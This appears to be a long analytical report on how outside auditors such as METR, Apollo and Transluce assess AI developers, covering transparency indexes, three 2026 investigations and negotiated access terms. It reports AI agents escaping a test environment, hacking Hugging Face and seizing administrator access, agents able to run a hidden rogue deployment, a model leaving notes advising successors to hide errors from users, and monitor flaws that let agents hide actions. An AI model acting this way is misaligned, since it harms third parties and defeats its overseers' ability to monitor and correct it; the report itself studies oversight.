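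Wan and colleagues now generally award the point when a company says that it lacks the information and names the party that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used. A company can also earn the point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. An auditor who receives such an answer at least knows whom to ask next.

A blank can also result from how researchers framed the question. The Future of Life Institute found no mention, at any of the nine companies, of independent experts reviewing the company's own dangerous-capability tests. Yet METR had published a review of Anthropic's argument in May 2026, before the institute's cut-off date; the argument concerned automated research. The review probably didn't count because the institute looked at one flagship model per company, and METR had reviewed a different kind of document. The institute also found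 no human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, for any of the nine flagships. Anthropic had run two, but for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before the one the institute examined.

High scores are as easy to misread as blanks. In the transparency index, a company earns a point for disclosing its risk thresholds whether they are strict or lax, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers try to judge quality, but some of their indicators have little to do with it. Under "information sharing", they consider whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company that published all its test results could still do badly on the second indicator.

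A company's conduct can also contradict a good policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against one person. The institute credits investigative journalists with exposing practices that companies had not disclosed. A questionnaire answered by the companies themselves is unlikely to reveal such practices.

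### Whether scoring changes behaviour

Indexes sometimes lead companies to disclose new information. In 2024 companies published information for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. Some of it was easy to give, such as a statement that the company had not used human labour to create training data, but several companies also revealed how much computing they had used. In 2025 scores rose by nearly 10 points on average between the first draft and the final version, mostly because companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers.

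The most encouraging example is security. An earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about how they protected their models' weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that their questions prompted some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly. But the eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to leave other questions blank. The researchers asked only for a general description, which would be of little help to a thief, and so got answers on a subject where secrecy has a real purpose.

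Other gains did not last. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025. The number of companies willing to write a report halved. Of the six companies in every edition, Meta and OpenAI went from being the two most transparent to the two least.

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little benefit in a high one. If so, an index can discourage a company from disclosing far less than its rivals but will not persuade it to disclose far more. Some companies are not discouraged from disclosing less, since xAI scored 14.

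None of this proves what the companies would have done without the index. There is no comparison group of similar, unscored companies, and over the same years the scored companies also faced new laws, lawsuits and leadership changes. Wan and colleagues also have an interest in showing that their index works.

The individual answers may be more useful to an auditor than the totals. Anthropic scored 11 points more than OpenAI in 2025, having disclosed 13 things that OpenAI had not, while OpenAI had disclosed two that Anthropic had not. Google and Amazon had similar totals, but Google earned ten points that Amazon missed, and Amazon earned eight that Google missed. An auditor asking a developer for one of these missing items could cite the rival's disclosure as a precedent, after checking that the rival still discloses it.

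## Three investigations of 2026 and what they were allowed to see

Scores and questionnaires show which subjects a developer avoids, but not what an auditor would find inside the company. Three investigations that METR completed in 2026 give a better idea of that. In May it published a report on the risks from AI systems at work inside four developers, in August an inquiry into a hacking incident at OpenAI, and in November an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The developers showed METR far more than they show the public, but kept some control over what it could disclose.

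### What METR offers and what it asks for

METR's usual terms address several of developers' worries about auditors. It takes no payment for its assessments, so a developer can't threaten to withhold a fee. It secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Developers could still withdraw its access and free use of their models.

To prevent leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers involved know that an unreleased model exists, when METR will test it, or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This helps with the fear that an auditor who works with several rivals will carry ideas from one to another, but it protects less against theft. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had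 later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably cite the episode when it insists that auditors read its records on site.

In return, METR wants to be able to tell readers what is missing. Under its terms with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This does little harm to a developer with real secrets. A developer that refused such terms would have to explain why readers shouldn't know that something was missing.

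### Four developers in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could deliberately cause harm inside an AI company where they work. METR asked what the agents were able to do, why they might try to cause harm, and whether the company would stop them. Tests of released products could not have settled this, because companies use their most capable models internally before they sell them, and nobody outside can see how a company watches its own agents.

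The report took METR 18 weeks of pitching, contracts, questionnaires and negotiated redactions. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on how to structure and negotiate the agreements. OpenAI and Google gave outside testers two to three weeks before recent releases, which would barely have been enough time for the paperwork. An audit on this scale is therefore hard to repeat for every new model, and readers learned in May about systems that the companies had been running in February and March.

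METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR then wrote a private report for each company. METR says each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control over the rest, including METR's opinions.

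Readers can't tell how much the companies removed. METR's short statement about redactions did not cover silent withdrawals or the unflattering claims METR itself had left out.

Even so, METR could publish the uncomfortable conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. According to The Decoder, the report also documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against the clear intentions of their developers or users.

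Four companies allowed this finding to be published, though they could have withdrawn. It probably helped that the bad news was about all four, because a finding about the whole industry damages each company less than the same finding about that company alone. But a joint conclusion gives customers little help in choosing between the four, and gives regulators little idea which to investigate first.

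### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated and wrote its own report. It also asked for an outside analysis, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

METR had already published a proposal on July 28 that set out the questions outside investigators should answer after an incident of this kind, the access they might need, and how they should share the results. The Decoder reports that the central questions included the "motives" behind the agents' behaviour.

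OpenAI agreed to something much narrower. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its scope as how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three concentrated on July 7 to 13, but Representative Casar's office gives the period as June 26 to July 13, so they may also have had some earlier data.

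METR's proposal had centred on the causes of the behaviour, but the agreement excluded them. Wijk and colleagues write that it also excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation, and its planned fixes. OpenAI's report says that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between July 13 and 19. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that what happened next was outside the auditors' remit.

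OpenAI had planned for the auditors to spend two days on its premises. After they noted gaps in the data in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data and run more experiments, for a total of six days over three visits. They got fuller transcripts of the agents' work only on the last visit.

This is the clearest case in the three investigations of an auditor getting more than the developer first offered. The auditors had shown OpenAI which gaps weakened the report. OpenAI presumably wanted people to believe the report, and it could see from the drafts what readers would learn about the missing data if it did nothing. A statement of limits can therefore be useful before publication, because the developer still has time to supply some of what is missing.

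The auditors still could not query the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That makes the restriction harder to dismiss as an excuse, but OpenAI had imposed it and could presumably have lifted it for a supervised test. The auditors could read records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, but could not test whether the model would do the same thing under different circumstances.

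The three auditors had far too many transcripts to read in six days, so they relied mostly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, at the company's expense. GPT-5.6 Sol had played a small part in the incident, and the auditors wrote that they could not rule out that it had lied or misled them in some of its analysis. With more time on site, they could have checked more of its work by hand.

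### How OpenAI influenced the text

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the auditors' report. According to Redwood Research, the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. A statement at the top of the report would tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the auditors could not describe. The auditors stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

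The auditors also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They admitted that, in drafting it, they had tried not to deter OpenAI or other companies from inviting outsiders again. It is hard to know how much difference this made. An auditor under no such pressure might have used harsher words for the same facts, or included facts that these three left out. Readers can at least allow for the pressure, because the auditors disclosed it.

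OpenAI's own report drew partly on the auditors' work, but the auditors did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI's use of their work therefore does not imply that they endorsed its report.

The redaction statement was accurate but did little to satisfy the critics, most of whom objected to limits OpenAI had set before the auditors arrived. Fortune (2026) asked why the investigators had only six days, why OpenAI had confined them to the attack on Hugging Face, and why they could not use the main model. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the New York Times, wrote to OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms of the audit. Representative Casar also wrote to the company, complaining of "hand-picked investigators" with supervised access and noting the investigators' own doubts about the AI-assisted analysis. Axios' *Scoop* (2026)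 called the inquiry incomplete when it reported that Senator Hawley was looking into the incident. OpenAI did not respond to Axios.

OpenAI deserves some credit because, as Platformer notes, it had no obligation to make this much public. The inquiry also corrected outsiders' mistaken public account of why the agents had attacked.

OpenAI's reasons for setting these limits are less clear. Trade secrecy would explain withholding the unreleased model, and perhaps much of its training. It is a weaker explanation for preventing the auditors from examining how staff responded, because a record of who knew what, and when, reveals little about how to build a model. The auditors were already reading internal transcripts on site under a right of redaction, and the same arrangement could have protected that record. This limit looks more like an attempt by OpenAI to protect itself from a finding. But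 OpenAI may also have thought two days were too short for a wider inquiry, or its lawyers may have advised against one, and outsiders cannot tell.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's research began with weaker evidence. In its May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument about automated research. METR objected to the internal survey's sample size, the coarseness of its questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

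From August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. The May criticism may have helped bring about the investigation, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

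METR got most of what it asked for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its summary of the data, which included:

- test scores for unreleased models
- records of computing use and of gains in efficiency
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed which advances
- surveys of how much faster each team thought AI made it
- about 15 interviews with key staff

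Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the best informed at the company on the question, also spent a lot of time collecting and explaining data. Anthropic excluded the most sensitive subjects from the interviews, and in a few cases it refused to share relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

Most of the withholding came later. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as aimed at confidential information that could help other AI developers to advance. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the key evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss given the redactions, and METR told readers that this table and its other explanations covered every redaction that mattered to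 its conclusions. On the main questions, the division was roughly this:

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic kept out |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR | More detailed estimates |
| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | Most of it, probably | Exactly what is driving it |
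| Is anything about to slow it down? | METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but was not confident | The analysis of possible obstacles |
| What did METR see? | A summary of the data | The detailed description |

Some public evidence supported the estimate of the pace. Scores on Anthropic's index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

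Some of the evidence that remained was weak. METR could report that staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* traces this figure to interviews and to informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. METR regarded the poll answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. The public evidence is therefore a poor sample of the whole case, since its most striking number is among the least reliable and much of what persuaded METR is missing.

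### Whether Anthropic was protecting a secret

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them, saying that the details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

What METR was allowed to publish mostly fits this explanation. Anthropic removed the dull details and left the doubling in, whereas a company that wanted to hide the finding would have done the reverse. Anthropic also let METR publish a review of its August risk report on the same day. METR had read both the public version and a private one, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

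The test was not hard, however. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and news that its models were improving twice as fast as before may please investors even if it worries safety officials. The finding that Anthropic's own report had understated the acceleration was less welcome, but it was far from evidence that the company had caused harm. Anthropic's conduct here shows that it will publish an awkward conclusion while restricting access to the evidence, but not what it would do with a conclusion that could lead to a lawsuit.

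Access to unreleased models changed what METR could say. Those models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model, and made it hard to argue that the underlying rate of progress had barely changed. Testing through the public API would not have revealed this. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still make that argument.

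Readers who accept the estimate are mostly trusting METR. METR itself wrote that the report did not achieve transparency about the evidence, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal with such high stakes. One reason to trust that judgment is that the result seems to have surprised METR. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was probably not trying to confirm what it already believed.

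Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a sign that there is a stronger case than the one METR could publish. METR didn't go quite that far. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Reading that evidence might make someone more confident of the doubling, or it might only show how hard the doubling is to measure.

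### Limits on the auditor and limits on the reader

OpenAI barred the auditors from whole subjects but removed little that mattered from their report. Anthropic let METR see nearly everything it had asked for, then removed most of the best evidence from the public version.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Inquiry at OpenAI | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 18 weeks, with negotiations | 6 days on site | 11 weeks |
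| What METR saw | The best internal models, their chain of thought, facts about internal use | Transcripts of the attack, in full only at the end | Research data, scores of unreleased models, interviews |
| What it did not see | Not public | The main model; the causes; OpenAI's response | A few items and interview topics |
| What readers did not see | Evidence the companies did not approve, and claims METR dropped | Some details, described in agreed words | Most of the best evidence |
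| What METR could conclude | Agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment | How the agents behaved in the attack, but not why | Progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI |

If the auditor is competent and honest, the public is better off with Anthropic's arrangement, because METR could answer the questions it had set out to answer. At OpenAI, even a perfect auditor could not have explained why the agents behaved as they did. But Anthropic's arrangement requires more trust, because almost nobody outside the two organizations can check the reasoning, and a mistake by METR could go unnoticed for a long time.

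An auditor that must choose between seeing details and being free to publish them should therefore usually choose to see them. Access lets it judge how important the details are, and it can always tell readers that it has seen something it may not describe. Auditors without an established reputation have less reason to make this trade, because readers will not trust their account of what they left out.

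### What further requests and public statements achieved

When a developer's first offer fell short, the requests that later succeeded were for more of the same kind of material. OpenAI had already agreed to show the auditors transcripts, and it gave them fuller ones after they showed what was missing. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where METR's view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. The sources don't record METR getting a whole category of material that a developer had firmly refused. OpenAI did not widen the inquiry to cover the causes or its own response, and there is no sign that Anthropic handed over the few items it considered too sensitive.

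These developers had all agreed to take part, and a developer that has invited auditors in risks embarrassment if their report contains little. A developer that has refused any audit doesn't face that risk, so the return visits to OpenAI are poor evidence that persistence would work on one that refuses. The three investigations also don't show how often METR asks for an assessment and gets nothing, because they wouldn't include a company that said no when METR first proposed one.

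The statements of limits had more effect outside the companies than inside them. After the OpenAI inquiry, journalists and members of Congress could ask about particular exclusions because the auditors had listed them in the opening paragraph of their report. Senator Blumenthal's letter cites METR's report and newspaper coverage of the audit's terms. By then the auditors had left, and nothing in these exchanges shows that OpenAI let them back in to finish their work.

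After the statement, an Anthropic co-founder publicly defended the redactions and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, but the evidence remained redacted. Some of the redactions were also hard to describe, because a clear account of what was missing would have revealed what METR had agreed to protect. An auditor can't completely avoid this problem, but it can ask before the work starts which subjects it will be able to name.

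Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should want to see METR's full report and should subpoena Anthropic for it and for whatever else the company knows. METR could not have forced Anthropic to publish the missing pages, but in its statement it told anyone with the power to demand the pages that they exist.

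## The terms on which auditors work inside AI companies

METR negotiated each of its three investigations separately. Between September and December 2026, auditors and developers bargained over more lasting terms for embedded auditors. Each side could cite the other's public statements, so the talks show how far an objective standard can help an auditor who cannot compel anything.

### The pledges, the accord and the letter

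After the news of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September essay that AI companies bring in outside auditors to work alongside their staff. He said the auditors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. Altman promised auditors "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon added that they should have "editorial independence".

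Normally an auditor has to request particular files, and so has to know or guess that they exist. An employee can browse the company's systems, ask a colleague what went wrong last month and follow up on the answer. With employee-like access, an auditor could do the same, and the developer would have to name and justify anything it wanted to keep closed.

Later in September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies that joined included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. One of the accord's four safety measures was a promise to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it didn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could keep its promise with almost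 any outside review.

The auditors had by then published something more exact. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of testing organisations behind AEF-1, released an open letter on September 18. More than 100 people signed it at first and more than 200 by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

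- **Independence.** Auditors keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
- **Variety.** Each developer brings in several auditing organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with the staff.
- **Transparency.** Auditors can describe their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions are subject to a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
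- **Protection from retaliation.** Auditors are safe from retaliatory lawsuits, and have funding that continues even if their conclusions are unflattering.
- **Access.** Auditors can use the same systems, data and offices as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and can speak to relevant staff one to one. Sensitive data about customers and other third parties is excepted.

The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard, and says that METR, Transluce and SecureBio had already begun to use it.

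The conditions make generous exceptions for developers' secrets. A developer that wanted only to protect its training methods and its customers' data could accept the transparency condition almost as written. It would find the access condition harder to accept, because auditors would see the methods even if they could not publish them. An objection to the terms on editorial control is therefore stronger evidence than an objection to access that a developer wants to protect something else.

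### The October talks

In private, the companies asked for more control than they had offered in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded auditors could publish. One of Reuters' sources said that by October 8, Anthropic's talks with some auditors appeared to have changed.

The companies feared that a published report might reveal a trade secret, and that an auditor's employee might carry one to a rival. To reduce the second risk, the parties discussed having the company's staff watch the auditors at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But an engineer may speak less freely with a minder in the room, and exclusive assignments tie up auditors in a field that has few of them.

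Neither fear is a good reason for editorial control. Control over the published report doesn't stop an auditor who leaves for a rival from taking along what they remember, and a right to redact specified secrets is enough to keep those secrets out of print. Editorial control also lets a company change a conclusion or its wording when no secret is involved. The companies may have asked for it out of caution, since lawyers tend to start with the broadest protection they can think of, but a company that feared the findings would also want it.

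A developer's secrets are hard to separate from an auditor's findings. Another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the information an auditor needs to judge a model's risk can be information the developer regards as crucial intellectual property. For example, a description of how a developer rewards its model during training could help a competitor, but it could also explain why the model learned to deceive.

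Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that seeking significant control did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it may have described some. It said that auditors it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let auditors disclose whether it had made major redactions.

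In June, OpenAI staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they wrote a 61-page report for the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

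That summary still disclosed that the researchers had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. By the time it came out on October 22, OpenAI could say that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, though the researchers had not verified this. It is easier for a company to admit a fault after fixing it, so the ten weeks between the end of the tests and publication probably helped.

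Nobody has explained publicly why Anthropic changed its position between October 5 and 8. The Forum's letter was more than two weeks old by then, so its publication alone cannot explain the timing. The Reuters story appeared the following week, although reporters may have been asking questions earlier. METR staff had also been working at Anthropic since August, and their record of keeping secrets may have done more to relax the terms than any argument about fairness.

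### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the information to auditors, who give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

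The METR team has company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its examiners.

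Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. When the subject of an audit is commercially sensitive, categories that look narrow in a contract may still cover most of the important evidence. For example, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's November report on the company's research.

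METR is the only auditor on these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a system of three tiers:

| Tier | What the auditor sees | What it can publish | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Its findings without approval, after redactions it can challenge publicly | Nobody reported |
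| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio had published a trial review of one Anthropic risk report and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August edition. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

A developer has a reasonable case for starting new auditors at the lowest level, because it doesn't know whether they can keep a secret, and a mistaken disclosure about biological weapons could do real harm. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an auditor hoping for promotion has a reason to be tactful about the company in its first report, which is also the one Anthropic can block. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the conditions for promotion in advance and limiting them to matters such as security and accuracy.

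### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro quotes OpenAI as offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen according to what each assessment needed. OpenAI promised much less than employee-like access, because it again decides what each assessment needs.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities within that run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have reached only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will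 help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce and Apollo have published more about their terms. Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's internal tests can detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Apollo will spend four months studying whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. The concern is plausible because, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model leaving notes that advised its successors to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

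| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, with three exceptions | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only; raw chain of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records, for agreed claims and periods |
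| Staff selection | Not reported | OpenAI approves each member of the team | Not reported |
| Interviews | Employees may talk as they would to a colleague | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may say whether it agrees | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |
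| Publication | No veto | Editorial control, but no results from internal-only models | Two reports; remarks by staff need confirmation |
| Payment | None | None; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |
| Appeals | METR can dispute redactions publicly | To executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | A dispute procedure, details not reported |

Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four auditors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's list approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces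 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen its relationships with auditors, and that auditors could ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the auditors had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the claims being tested. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

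Employees who have seen colleagues fired may also hesitate to speak to auditors, whatever the reason for the firings. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three believe it fired them for advocating safety, but OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the case involved confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the auditors who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

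### Terms that make a refusal visible

OpenAI kept the final say over what Transluce and Apollo can see. In exchange, the auditors got several rights to tell others when OpenAI uses that power.

Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that Transluce will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still withhold anything it considers dangerous to share, but readers will find out that it refused. If Transluce asks for the transcripts of a failed test and OpenAI says no, readers learn that such transcripts probably exist. This removes some of the doubt that protects silent companies in Dye's model.

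The record will be incomplete if Transluce avoids asking for things it expects OpenAI to refuse. An auditor in this position should make the important requests early and in writing, even if they seem hopeless. It should also describe each request exactly, because "OpenAI declined two requests" could refer to harmless files or damning ones.

Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If managers remove an embarrassing passage from the public version, the committee will still read it. Transluce can raise concerns directly with the committee, which has the standing to ask executives questions that Transluce cannot.

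Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about OpenAI's unreleased models, so OpenAI's committee may be the only outside check on management for those models. The risks from agents working inside the company come largely from such models. A ban on naming or describing an unreleased model would protect OpenAI's product plans, but a ban on all results also blocks general findings such as "the company's tests missed deception in its newest model". Transluce's published terms don't require the committee to act on what it reads or to tell the public.

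Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Employees sometimes misremember or talk about things they don't know well, so a company can reasonably object to an auditor publishing a casual remark as fact. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

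Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish what it finds. If it can't get the logs, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. A formal false denial would be riskier for OpenAI than ignoring a rumour. If OpenAI declines to answer, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about monitoring. That would give readers reason to treat OpenAI's assurances about monitoring with more caution, without revealing what the engineer said.

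According to UA.News, OpenAI can still withhold or redact information it gives Apollo on grounds such as intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Few contracts make this distinction so directly.

A dishonest developer could get around this rule, since it could nearly always find some intellectual property in an unfavourable document. But the rule lets Apollo fairly ask what a competitor could do with the words deleted in each redaction. If the answer is unconvincing, Apollo can propose a version that leaves out the technical detail and keeps the result. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's rights to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and describes them as essential to the pilot.

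Because Apollo and Transluce published their terms, each can ask for the other's. Apollo could ask to send an unredacted copy to the board committee, and Transluce could ask for the ban on withholding information for being unfavourable. OpenAI would struggle to argue that a term it had accepted with one auditor was unreasonable with another.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this restriction would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their developers' intentions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*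 (2026).

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said the auditors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

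The two accounts are compatible. Meinke described how little Apollo had been offered, and Chen described the same offer as a start. Whether one training run is enough depends on which of Apollo's four claims it is meant to test:

| Claim Apollo will assess | What records of one training run could show |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Evidence about that run, but not about other stages or models |
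| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | Something, if Apollo can test versions of the model saved during the run |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Almost nothing, since this needs records of employees using the models |
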